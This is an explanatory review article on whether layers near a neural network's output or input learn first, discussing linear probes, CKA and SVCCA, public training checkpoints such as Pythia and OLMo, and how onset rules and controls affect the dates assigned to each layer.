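# Do the output layers of a neural network learn to classify before the input layers?

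## What does it mean for one layer to learn before another?

A neural network classifier is a stack of layers that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a score for each of a fixed set of classes. Training gradually changes the weights of every layer until the correct class usually gets the highest score, but the layers may become useful at different times. Some researchers find that information about the task appears first in the layers near the output, while others find that the layers near the input reach their final form first. Both groups speak of layers "learning first", but the phrase can refer to several different events.

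"Early" and "late" describe depth throughout: early layers sit near the input and late layers near the output, however far training has gone.

### Layers, loss and gradient

The input is a list of numbers, $h_0$. Layer $\ell$ computes $h_\ell = f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}; \theta_\ell)$, where $\theta_\ell$ are the layer's weights. The vector $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, and its entries are activations. After the last layer, $L$, a linear map called the readout gives each class $c$ a score, or logit, $s_c = w_c \cdot h_L$, where $w_c$ is the row of the readout matrix for that class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{s_c} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. For an example whose correct class is $y$, the loss is the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, which is zero when $p_y = 1$ and large when $p_y$ is close to zero.

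*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) attaches a linear probe to each layer of a neural network. A probe is a separate linear classifier trained on one layer's frozen activations. It measures how well a linear boundary can separate the classes at that depth, without affecting the network's own training.

The gradient lists, for every weight in the network, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An optimizer moves the weights in the opposite direction. Backpropagation computes the gradient from the output layer down to the input layer. At the readout, the gradient for class $c$'s row $w_c$ is $(p_c - 1)\,h_L$ if $c$ is the correct class and $p_c\,h_L$ otherwise, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of $c$ and $h_L$ is the last hidden state. An update therefore moves the correct class's row toward $h_L$ and the other rows away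 from it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) describes this motion in language models. The error signal at the last hidden state is $\delta_L = \sum_c p_c w_c - w_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Each layer passes the signal down as $\delta_{\ell-1} = J_\ell^\top \delta_\ell$, where $J_\ell$ holds the derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input.

All layers thus receive an update at every step. But each layer's update depends on the hidden state from the layers below and on the error signal that comes through the readout and the layers above, all of which start from random weights. Backpropagation alone therefore doesn't determine which layers learn first, because poor input could hold back a late layer and a poor error signal could hold back an early one.

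### Predicting the next token is classification

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) describes language-model pretraining as a classification task in which the word-embedding layer typically serves as the classifier. In a language model, the readout is also called the "unembedding", and each of its rows produces the score for one token. After the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", raising the score for "are" lowers the probability of "is" and of every other token.

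The token classes are less tidy than those of an image benchmark, though. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) points out that they are numerous and imbalanced, and that the same words can have several legitimate continuations. No model can therefore bring the next-token loss to zero. The training labels also differ in a way that matters for dating when layers learn. An image classifier trains directly on the labels that a probe later predicts, but a language model isn't trained on labels for properties such as sentiment or grammatical number. These properties affect its loss only as far as they help to predict tokens.

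### The residual stream

Most language models are transformers, in which every layer adds to a running hidden state instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularized the view of this running sum as a "residual stream". *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at one token position as

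$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

The attention part brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward part works on each position separately. If a layer writes nothing relevant, what was already in the stream stays there. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) adds that the stream keeps the same coordinates from the first layer to the last, whereas the original residual networks for images changed theirs at regular intervals.

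Leaving aside a normalization just before the readout, each logit is a sum, because the final hidden state is a sum. One term comes from the input embedding and one from each layer's update. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls the first term the direct path. This path skips every layer, so a model can in principle learn some crude predictions, such as which token tends to follow which, before any of its middle layers contributes anything useful. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) reports that even in trained models, the last layers often barely update the residual stream.

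Later layers can inherit information that earlier layers write into the residual stream, which makes it harder to tell which layers learned first. Suppose layer 3 writes the sentiment of a sentence into the stream. A probe will then probably succeed at layers 4 to 16 as well, even if those layers have learned nothing about sentiment. A probe's success at a late layer is evidence about what the late layers have learned only if probes on the early layers fail at the same checkpoint.

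Addition also doesn't guarantee that information survives, since a later layer can cancel what an earlier one wrote. Readability can also fall during training. In vision transformers, *Hypernym Bias* (2025) found that probes on the initial layers classified images better at the start of training than at the end. The paper's explanation is that training removes excess information from the token the model uses for classification.

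### Public checkpoints

To find out when a layer learned something, we need checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at successive points in training. The most widely used set is Pythia, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released for this kind of research in *Pythia* (2023). It has eight model sizes, from 70 million parameters in 6 layers to 12 billion in 36. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. All models trained on the same version received the same data in the same order, and a script can rebuild the exact batch used at any step.

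Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints: one at initialization, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps to step 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens. The models have separate matrices for the input embedding and the readout, so a researcher can track each one on its own. The small transformers in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) instead use one matrix for both, so an update to the readout also changes the input embedding.

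Pythia's checkpoints get further apart just as probing scores start to improve. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) probed models of this family for seven linguistic properties, including sentiment. Scores began to improve around step 1,000 and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000. Only ten checkpoints cover that period, so two layers that improve within the same thousand steps may appear to do so at the same time.

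PolyPythias addresses a different weakness, the reliance on a single run. It adds nine runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with about 7,000 checkpoints in total. Each new seed changes both the starting weights and the composition of the batches. With ten runs per size, one can check whether a gap between two layers recurs or came from one lucky initialization. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs are outliers with spikes in their loss, which shows the risk of relying on one run. The probing results published with the release don't show whether one layer learns before another, because van der Wal and colleagues combined all layers into one weighted sum before probing.

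The third family is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). *OLMo* (2024) released more than 500 checkpoints per model at intervals of 1,000 steps, along with the corpus and tools to reproduce the data order. AI2's *OLMo* repository has checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps for the second-generation models, which have 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. A thousand steps covers more text in a larger model. By AI2's step and token counts, it covers about 2 billion tokens for the 1B model and over 8 billion for the 13B.

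AI2 also has a separate set of checkpoints for the start of training, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, saved every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps. AI2 made it in a later rerun from the same starting weights, and warns that it isn't identical to the original run. It has no checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,000, where Pythia has ten. Its checkpoints are still close together by general standards. OLMo 3 7B has a checkpoint roughly every 4 billion tokens and Apertus 8B, another open model, has one roughly every 210 billion, according to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). The first of those Apertus checkpoints comes after about as much text as Pythia is trained on in 100,000 steps.

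### Four events that "learning first" can name

Sentiment is a convenient example. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, wrote 210 pairs of sentences that differ in one adjective, such as "excellent food" against "terrible food", and probed the OLMo 2 1B checkpoints with them. If the model is given the second sentence followed by "Overall, the meal was", it should score "bad" above "good".

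Sentiment can become readable at a layer, meaning that a linear probe can recover it there. The layer's onset is the first checkpoint at which the probe's accuracy passes a stated criterion. Reblitz-Richardson puts the onset for the sentiment pairs at step 2,000, but such dates depend heavily on the sentences. The onset was at step 1,000 for pairs that differ in one morally loaded word, and at about step 5,000 for pairs in which mild words take on a moral meaning only from their context. A probe that detects only the word "terrible" passes the same test as one that detects the sentiment of the whole sentence.

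A layer can also settle, meaning its representation approaches the one it has at the end of training. Researchers measure this without labels by comparing activations across checkpoints, using scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA). Settling can continue long after readability has levelled off. In the PolyPythias runs, most probe scores were stable after step 10,000, but the directions the probes used kept turning until the end, by smaller and smaller angles between checkpoints. Those angles roughly follow the learning rate, so some of the turning may reflect only the size of the optimizer's steps. Reblitz-Richardson reports a similar plateau, with accuracy on the moral pairs near 95% from step 4,000 on, and proposes the amount of noise a probe can tolerate as a finer measure. But late layers have activations about eight times larger, which makes them seem robust to a fixed amount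 of noise, and most of the apparent change after the plateau disappears once the noise is scaled to match.

Readable information may also have no effect on the output. It is causally used only if removing or altering it changes what the model produces. He and colleagues give an example from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B's training. For "The keys to the cabinet", the model's own readout scores "is" above "are", but the readout from the end of training, applied to the same hidden state, correctly scores "are" higher. This shows that a hidden state can contain a distinction that the output doesn't yet reflect, although swapping readouts doesn't test the effect of removing the information. Reblitz-Richardson looked for causal use in OLMo 3 7B and found the strongest probes and the strongest causal effects in different parts of the network. The paper calls this an uncontrolled observation, and the location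 of the best probe changed with the random seed.

The last event is when a layer's weights change most. This may not coincide with the other three events, because a layer's hidden state changes whenever the layers beneath it change, even if its own weights stay fixed. In a residual stream, it inherits their output directly. Weights can also change a lot without making sentiment any easier to read from the hidden state.

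An invented training run shows how these dates can come apart. Take a transformer with 16 layers, the depth of Pythia-1B, and suppose that a researcher finds the following for layers 2 and 14:

| Event | Layer 2 | Layer 14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights move most | step 256 | step 512 |
| Sentiment becomes readable | step 2,000 | step 1,000 |
| Sentiment becomes causally used | step 6,000 | step 3,000 |
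| Layer settles | step 5,000 | step 30,000 |

At step 1,000, layer 2 still gives each adjective an unrelated vector, and a probe trained on "terrible" and "excellent" fails on "dreadful" and "superb". Each layer above shifts the negative words slightly to one side, and by layer 14 a linear boundary can separate them from the positive ones. By step 2,000, layer 2 also separates them, but the output doesn't depend on it yet. If the researcher erases the sentiment direction at layer 2, the layers above rebuild it from the identity of the adjective. By step 6,000, the same erasure changes the answer. Layer 2 therefore settles before the model uses its sentiment information, while layer 14 is in use long before it settles. Layer 14 learns first if learning is measured by readability or causal use, but layer 2 learns first if it is measured by weight movement or settling.

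### Two patterns in the literature

Input-first order, which many papers call "bottom-up", is the older of the two claims. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (*SVCCA*, 2017) trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, and compared each layer during training with its final state. The layers closer to the input came close to their final states first, "with the exception of the very top layers".

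In the reverse, output-first order, late layers become relevant to the task at earlier checkpoints than early layers do. Billa reports a version of it in six small transformers trained on eight algorithmic tasks, from copying tokens to multiplication. The effective rank of the activations, an estimate of how many directions they occupy, collapsed and then recovered before accuracy rose. The collapse was deepest in the layers next to the output in all 32 combinations of task and model that Billa tested, and it spread from there toward the input. Effective rank isn't one of the four events above, but probes at each layer link it to readability, because the information that the model could not yet express was concentrated in the same late layers. Raghu and colleagues measured settling, so both results could hold in a single network, as they would in the invented run.

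## How do linear probes and CKA date a layer's learning?

Most of the evidence for either order comes from two measurements. Linear probes show when information about the labels becomes readable at a layer, and researchers mostly use CKA to find when a layer settles. Both give a score for every layer at every checkpoint, so researchers need a rule to turn each layer's scores into a single date. The choice of rule can change which layer comes first.

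### Probing every layer at every checkpoint

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they compared them to thermometers at different points in the network. Dating a layer's learning with probes takes five steps:

1. Load one checkpoint and freeze its weights.
2. Run labeled inputs through the network and save one layer's activations.
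3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from those activations, using only part of the inputs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the rest of the inputs.
5. Repeat this for every layer and every checkpoint.

For a hidden state $h_\ell$, the logistic regression computes $\text{softmax}(W h_\ell + b)$, which has nearly the same form as the network's own readout. Fitting $W$ and $b$ is a convex problem, so a bad local minimum can't explain a low score. Each layer needs a separate probe at each checkpoint, so Reblitz-Richardson needed 592 probes for each dataset to cover 16 layers at 37 checkpoints.

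The scores also depend on which hidden states the researcher probes, since a transformer has one for every token. Reblitz-Richardson averages them over the sentence, while He and colleagues use only the one at the end of the prompt. For "The keys to the cabinet", an average includes the hidden state of "keys". A probe could then detect the plural from that word, even if no layer had yet carried the information to the position where the model predicts the verb.

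The split between training and test inputs matters too. He and colleagues keep all prompts with the same main noun on the same side of the split. If "keys" appeared on both sides, the probe could succeed by memorizing that it is plural.

Some measurement choices favor particular layers. In Inception v3, an image classifier, some layers have too many activations to probe, so Alain and Bengio gave every probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations. That was a quarter of the activations at one layer and less than 0.3% at another, and they found no fair alternative. Transformers mostly avoid this problem because all their layers have the same width. But Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, warns of a different problem that affects Pythia's architecture. The usual option for saving its hidden states applies the final normalization only to the last one, so comparing the last layer with the others also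 means comparing normalized activations with unnormalized ones.

### Comparing activations with CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing two sets of activations on the same inputs. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per input and one column per activation, and let $Y$ be a second matrix for the same inputs, possibly with a different number of columns. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

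$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

For example, with three inputs and a single activation on each side, the columns could be $X = (1, 0, -1)$ and $Y = (2, -1, -1)$, which both have mean zero. Then $Y^\top X = 2 + 0 + 1 = 3$, and the numerator is its square, 9. The denominator is the product of $X^\top X = 2$ and $Y^\top Y = 6$, which is 12, so CKA is $9/12 = 0.75$. With one column on each side, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient.

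With many columns, CKA is easier to understand through pairs of inputs. The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, so it shows which inputs have similar activations in that layer. $YY^\top$ does the same for the other set of activations. As the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two matrices when each is treated as one long vector. In the example, the two matrices have dot product 9 and lengths 2 and 6, so CKA is again $9/(2 \times 6) = 0.75$.

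Because CKA compares pairs of inputs, its score doesn't change when the neurons are reordered, or when all the activations are rotated or multiplied by a constant. Stretching the activations along a single direction does change the score, since CKA gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more.

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten convolutional networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. With CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% at best for SVCCA, the older measure that Raghu and colleagues used. This is good evidence that CKA can be used to match similar layers in trained networks, but weaker evidence that it can accurately date changes within a single training run.

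CKA can track how similar a layer's activations are to their final form, in which case $Y$ holds the same layer's activations at the final checkpoint. It can also track how closely the activations match the labels if $Y$ holds the labels instead, with one column per class.

A layer's CKA with its final checkpoint and its CKA with the labels can disagree. Suppose the first of the three inputs is a photograph of a cat and the other two show dogs. The label column for "cat" is $(1, 0, 0)$. After centering, it is $(2/3, -1/3, -1/3)$, which is the $Y$ of the example divided by three. Suppose also that a layer consists of one activation with the values $(1, 0, -1)$, which never change during training. Its CKA with the final checkpoint is 1 from the first step, so it counts as settled immediately. Its CKA with the labels is 0.75 throughout, although a linear probe could separate the cat from the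 dogs perfectly by drawing a boundary between 0 and 1. A probe can also use a direction along which the activations barely vary, and such a direction contributes almost nothing to CKA. A probe may therefore be able to read the classes from a layer well before the layer's CKA with the labels rises.

### From a curve to a date

Published onset rules differ. Reblitz-Richardson takes the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reaches 70%, which dates the network as a whole but can't show the order in which its layers learned. He et al. use a stricter rule in a related setting, where they probe the rows of Pythia's readout for broad word categories such as animals. Accuracy must reach at least 55%, must be at least 5 points above its value before training, and must stay there for three checkpoints in a row, so that a single lucky score doesn't count as onset.

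An invented example with two layers and four checkpoints shows how much depends on the rule:

| Probe accuracy | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early layer | 50% | 62% | 64% | 64% |
| Late layer | 50% | 60% | 80% | 95% |

With a fixed threshold of 75%, the late layer has its onset at checkpoint 3 and the early layer never has one. The early layer comes first if the onset is instead defined as the point where a layer has made half of its own final gain. The early layer gains 14 points in total, so its threshold is 57%, which it reaches at checkpoint 2. The late layer gains 45 points, so its threshold is 72.5%, which it reaches at checkpoint 3. The rule from He and colleagues would give a tie, with both onsets at checkpoint 2. Lowering the fixed threshold from 75% to 61% is also enough to put the early layer first.

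The same problem affects settling. Suppose an early layer's CKA with its own final state is 0.85, 0.91, 0.97 and 1 over four checkpoints, and a late layer's is 0.30, 0.70, 0.92 and 1. At a threshold of 0.9, the early layer settles at checkpoint 2 and the late layer at checkpoint 3. But the early layer's CKA rises by only 0.15 in total and doesn't pass half of that rise until checkpoint 3, while the late layer passes half of its 0.70 rise at checkpoint 2. An input-first result can therefore mean that the early layers started close to their final state.

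A fixed threshold is useful for finding when a layer becomes good enough for some use, while a relative threshold is useful for finding when the layer does most of its own improving. However, a relative threshold will assign an onset to a layer that gained two points by chance, and its dates move if training continues and the layer keeps improving. The order in which two layers learn is much more convincing if it holds under several reasonable rules than if it depends on one particular threshold.

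### Late layers have more computation behind them

Fixed thresholds also tend to favor late layers. Each layer works on the output of the layers below it, so in a trained network, probes are usually more accurate on late layers than on early ones. Alain and Bengio measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. The probe's error fell almost steadily from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the last, and only the last three of the 16 blocks got below 50%. With an onset threshold of 50% accuracy, the other 13 would never have an onset, however quickly they reached their final form.

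This can create an output-first order even when all layers learn together. Suppose every layer starts at accuracy $a_0$ and, by step $t$, has made the same fraction $g(t)$ of its own total gain $G_\ell$:

$$a_\ell(t) = a_0 + g(t)\, G_\ell.$$

Layer $\ell$ then reaches a threshold $\theta$ when $g(t) = (\theta - a_0)/G_\ell$, so a layer with a larger total gain reaches it sooner. With $a_0 = 50\%$ and $\theta = 65\%$, a late layer that gains 45 points in total reaches the threshold after a third of its gain, while an early layer that gains 20 points reaches it after three quarters. But both layers follow the same $g(t)$, so neither learned before the other, and the half-gain rule gives them the same onset.

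The confound can't explain every output-first result, though. If all layers learned together, their probe accuracies would start to rise at the same checkpoint. If the early layers instead stayed at their starting accuracy until the late layers had improved, that would be evidence that the late layers learned first, provided the probes were precise enough to detect a small rise in the early layers.

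The strength of the confound depends on the network and the task. In an image classifier that Kornblith and colleagues built with eight copies of each layer, probe accuracy stopped improving less than halfway up. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that in Pythia-6.9B, information about whether a text is true becomes readable gradually across many layers. Reblitz-Richardson's pairs whose moral meaning depends on context were most readable in layers 8 to 10 of 16, so a fixed threshold would favor the middle layers over the last ones for those pairs.

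### High scores before training

Both measurements can also give high scores when a network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found that its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Random layers can make classes easier to separate, so a probe accuracy of 98% doesn't prove that a network has been trained.

Maruyama and Pace found a similar problem in a language model, OLMo 3 7B. They tracked how it represents harmful requests at 39 checkpoints, using prompts from seven categories such as violence and privacy violations. Their harmless prompts came from a different dataset, Alpaca. For each category, they computed the average activation for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, then scored new prompts along the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. They measured success by AUROC, the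 probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC was about 0.9 or higher at the earliest checkpoints, including near initialization.

A model with random weights can't recognize harm, but it gives every token its own vector. Because the two datasets use different words, a linear direction can separate them by vocabulary. Maruyama and Pace tested this explanation by having a language model rewrite the test prompts in other words with the same meaning. Early AUROC dropped to roughly 0.6–0.8. They also compared harmful prompts from two other collections with copies whose harmful parts had been replaced by harmless content. On these, the untrained model's AUROC was about 0.5–0.7. Paraphrasing the harmless copies as well brought back high early scores, which suggests that the direction could also pick up differences in phrasing.

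This study doesn't show which layers learn first, because Maruyama and Pace used only layer 15. They chose that layer because it worked best in the finished chat model, and they compared averages instead of fitting a logistic regression. The write-up has not been peer reviewed, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with the help of language models, so I would put little weight on the exact numbers.

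The dates that probes give may reflect each dataset's vocabulary as much as the model. Reblitz-Richardson ran a classifier that uses only which words a sentence contains on four sets of sentence pairs. It scored 86% on the morally loaded words, 80% on sentiment, 63% on the pairs that need context and 59% on grammatical errors. The probes began to succeed on the four sets in the same order, with grammatical errors last at step 6,000.

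*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the first layer of a trained model, counting from the input, at which a probe can predict how uncertain the model's answers will be. In 12 of 24 combinations of model and task type, that probe did no better than a similar classifier that saw only the prompt's words.

CKA needs a baseline for the same reason. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA between two models was 0.612 after training and 0.864 with random weights. They attribute much of the similarity to the shared transformer architecture. They compared different models, not checkpoints of one model, so these numbers don't carry over directly to settling. But the random-weight result shows that a CKA of 0.85 can arise without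 any learning, so a layer whose CKA with its final state starts at 0.85 hasn't done 85% of its learning.

The average also hides large differences between layers. Usama and Chang split each trained model at the layer where a probe can first predict whether the answer will be correct. Average CKA between models was 0.875 below that point and 0.274 above it, so a single CKA threshold for all depths would be hard to justify. CKA can also come close to its maximum just because there are few inputs relative to the number of activations. An unbiased version of the score exists for this case.

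### Controls that make the dates more reliable

The simplest control is to run the same measurement on each layer at step 0, since random layers at different depths can start from different scores. Subtracting this baseline doesn't fully remove word cues, because training can make the same words easier to tell apart. In OLMo 2 1B, average probe accuracy on the morally loaded words rose from 59% at step 0 to a plateau near 95%. Much of that gain could come from vocabulary, because words alone are enough for 86% accuracy.

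Another common control is to shuffle the labels and refit the probe. If it still scores well on held-out inputs, the procedure is flawed. On the main tasks of He and colleagues, probes with shuffled labels stayed below 56% accuracy, where chance is 50%. But this control would not have exposed the problem with the harmfulness prompts. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to both words and meaning, so accuracy falls to chance whichever the probe was using. He and colleagues therefore also fit a probe to the prompt's tokens alone, which tests directly whether the words are enough to predict the labels.

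Out-of-distribution tests are stricter because they change the surface features of the inputs between training and testing. Reblitz-Richardson sorted the context-dependent moral pairs into four types, trained the probe on three, and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of the contrasting words. In one type, a person lies either to "protect" or to "humiliate" someone, and in another, a person gives bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. At the end of OLMo 2 1B's training, the probe scored 85%, against 60% for a classifier that used only the words. Early in training, the probe's accuracy rose from 55% at step 0 to about 82% by step 9,000. This rise is better evidence of learned meaning than the onset at step 1,000 for single words. Changing the phrasing of the test set can still introduce a new shortcut, as happened with the paraphrased prompts in the harmfulness study.

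The onset a probe finds can depend on how the data is split. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the probe on the context-dependent pairs with four random splits of the same data and found onsets at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. Each test set had only 40 pairs, or 80 sentences. At 70% accuracy, a single probe then has a standard error of about 5 points, which can easily put it on the wrong side of a threshold. With data like this, a gap of 1,000 steps between two layers would be weak evidence that one learned before the other. Using the same split for every layer helps somewhat, since an unusually hard test sentence then affects all of them. Measuring how much the dates vary between training runs requires several models trained from different seeds, as in PolyPythias, rather than new splits of the data.

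Finally, the checkpoints have to be close together. He et al. decided against using several public model families because their checkpoints are too far apart. OLMo 3 has no checkpoint between step 0 and step 1,000, TinyLlama's first comes at step 5,000, and SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps. If words become readable as early in those models as they did in OLMo 2 1B, every layer of TinyLlama or SmolLM3 might pass at the first checkpoint after initialization. By then the scores may also have reached their ceiling. Jiang points out that when several layers score close to 100%, choosing the "best" one only breaks a tie.

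## Do the layers near the input settle first?

Most of the evidence that layers near the input learn first comes from measuring when each layer settles. Since 2017, researchers have compared layers during training with their final states in convolutional networks, recurrent networks and language models, and early layers have usually approached theirs first. Vision transformers don't fit this pattern well. It is also unclear what the order means for learning, because a late layer's activations depend on every layer below it, and an early layer can look settled only because it has barely changed since initialization.

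### SVCCA and the CIFAR-10 networks

Raghu and colleagues treat a neuron as the list of its outputs on a fixed set of inputs, and a layer as the space of all linear combinations of its neurons. Their method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), compares two layers in two steps:

1. A singular value decomposition finds the directions along which each layer's activations vary most. SVCCA keeps just enough of them to explain 99% of the variance, because most of the low-variance directions are noise.
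2. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) picks one direction from each layer so that their values across the inputs correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it runs out of directions in the smaller layer.

This gives a list of correlations $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_c$, and the SVCCA similarity is their mean:

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} \rho_i.$$

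With a single activation on each side, $\bar{\rho}$ is the size of the ordinary correlation. For the three inputs in the earlier CKA example, $\bar{\rho}$ is 0.87, the square root of the CKA score of 0.75. With many activations, SVCCA and CKA can disagree much more. CCA ignores any invertible linear transformation, so stretching a layer's activations along one direction affects SVCCA only if it changes which directions the 99% cut keeps. CKA is sensitive to such stretching, so a layer that only rescales its directions toward the end of training could count as settled under SVCCA but not under CKA.

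The convolutional network had five convolutional layers, two hidden fully connected layers and an output layer. The residual network had three groups of ten blocks. Raghu and colleagues plotted a grid at 0%, 35%, 75% and 100% of training, comparing every layer at that point with every layer at the end. The diagonal of the grid compares each layer with its own final state. High similarity spreads along this diagonal from the input side, except at the very top layers, which indicates that layers nearer the input settle first.

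The residual network's grid also had stripes, because skip connections carry activations forward and make each layer resemble the ones before it. Some of a layer's similarity to its final state may therefore come from layers closer to the input.

### Freeze Training

If early layers settle first, updating them until the end of training may waste computation. Raghu and colleagues tested this with Freeze Training, which stops updating the layers one after another, starting at the input. In a network with $L$ layers, layer $\ell$ stops changing after a fraction $\ell/L$ of the training time, so with ten layers, the first would stop after a tenth of training and the fifth halfway through. For the residual network, they applied the same schedule to whole residual blocks.

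Both networks reached higher average test accuracy over ten runs with Freeze Training than with ordinary training. Freeze Training also took less computation, since backpropagation can stop at the lowest layer that is still learning. Raghu and colleagues compare the benefit to early stopping, with a different stopping point for each layer.

Freeze Training is an intervention, so it supports a stronger conclusion than the similarity plots do. The networks classified well without anything the early layers would have learned after they were frozen. This doesn't show that the early layers learned before the late ones, because the late layers kept training and could adapt to whatever features the frozen layers supplied. Freezing the late layers first would help to show whether the order matters.

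### Recurrent networks

SVCCA gives every pair of directions the same weight when it averages their correlations, including directions that the layer hardly uses. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that this can give a misleading estimate of when a layer settles. They compared each layer with its final state when the network already performed about as well as it ever would, and many of the correlations were still far from their final values.

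To see what was still changing, Morcos and colleagues compared a layer early in training with the same layer halfway through. They followed the 100 most similar and 100 least similar directions through the rest of the run. The most similar directions stayed stable, while the least similar soon became uncorrelated with their earlier values. They interpret the unstable directions as noise that is unnecessary for the network's task.

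Their remedy replaces the plain mean with a weighted one, $\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i$. The weight $\alpha_i$ is larger for directions that account for more of the layer's original activations, and the weights sum to 1. The weights can reverse the order of two layers, as an invented example shows. Suppose layer A has correlations of 1, 0.9 and 0.2 with its final state, with weights of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, and layer B's three correlations are all 0.8. The plain mean is 0.70 for A and 0.80 for B, so B looks more settled. With the weights, A scores about 0.93 and B still scores 0.80.

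Morcos and colleagues applied the weighted measure to LSTMs, recurrent networks that read text one token at a time. They trained the networks to predict the next word on two standard text collections, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. The early layers approached their final state before the later layers on both collections, and a deeper LSTM on WikiText-2 showed a similar pattern. Two simpler measures, cosine and Euclidean distance, gave the same order less clearly. The deeper network's result changed noticeably with the unweighted mean, so the evidence for input-first order is weaker there than in the shallow networks.

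### Input-first order in Pythia

Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, looked for the same order in transformers. They used CKA to compare each layer during training with the same layer at the final checkpoint, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They measured the attention and feed-forward updates separately, before the model adds them to the residual stream. This helps show when each layer settles, because each update contains only what that layer adds.

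At every model size, the updates of earlier layers approached their final form faster. Larger models also settled sooner overall. After 20% of training, average CKA in the 2.8B model was 0.8 for feed-forward updates and 0.7 for attention updates, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest models. This was mainly because more of the late layers settled early in the larger models. The gap between early and late layers therefore varies with model size, even within one family trained on the same data.

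Most linguistic properties become readable between steps 1,000 and 13,000. This study has only one checkpoint between those steps, at step 3,000, so it can't show much about the order in which layers settle during that period.

They also asked whether settling is related to effective rank, which they measured on weight matrices rather than on activations, as Billa did. They divide a matrix's singular values by their sum, then take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting values. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while one dominant value brings it close to 1. To compare models of different widths, they divide the effective rank by the number of dimensions available to the layer.

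For each model, they marked which layers settled early, meaning that CKA reached 0.45 within the first 10% of training. They also marked which layers' weights had an effective rank of at least 95% of the available dimensions at the end of training. For attention weights, the correlation between these two yes-or-no labels was 1.00 in the 70M model and 0.73 in the 2.8B model. For feed-forward weights, it was 0.63 in the 70M model and 0.11 in the 2.8B model. The perfect correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 70M model has only six layers.

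In the smaller models, the effective rank of the later layers tended to fall during training, and those layers also settled later. Diehl Martinez and colleagues stress that this relationship is only correlational. Low effective rank might make a layer settle later, or distance from the input might cause both.

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, found a similar order using a very different measure. ITDA builds a dictionary for each layer from that layer's activations. It takes activations one at a time and tries to reconstruct each from a few entries already in the dictionary. If the error is too large, the activation becomes a new entry, labeled with the prompt and token that produced it. The similarity between two dictionaries is the number of labels they share divided by the number of distinct labels in both. Two dictionaries of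 100 entries with 80 in common have a similarity of $80/120 = 0.67$.

Leask and colleagues first tested ITDA on sets of five GPT-2 models that differ in their random starting weights. ITDA matched a layer to its counterpart in another model 88% of the time for GPT-2 small and 89% for GPT-2 medium. The figures for CKA were 69% and 61%, compared with the 99.3% that Kornblith and colleagues reported for their convolutional networks. This suggests that CKA is worse at telling layers apart in transformers than in convolutional networks, which is a reason to use a second measure for Pythia.

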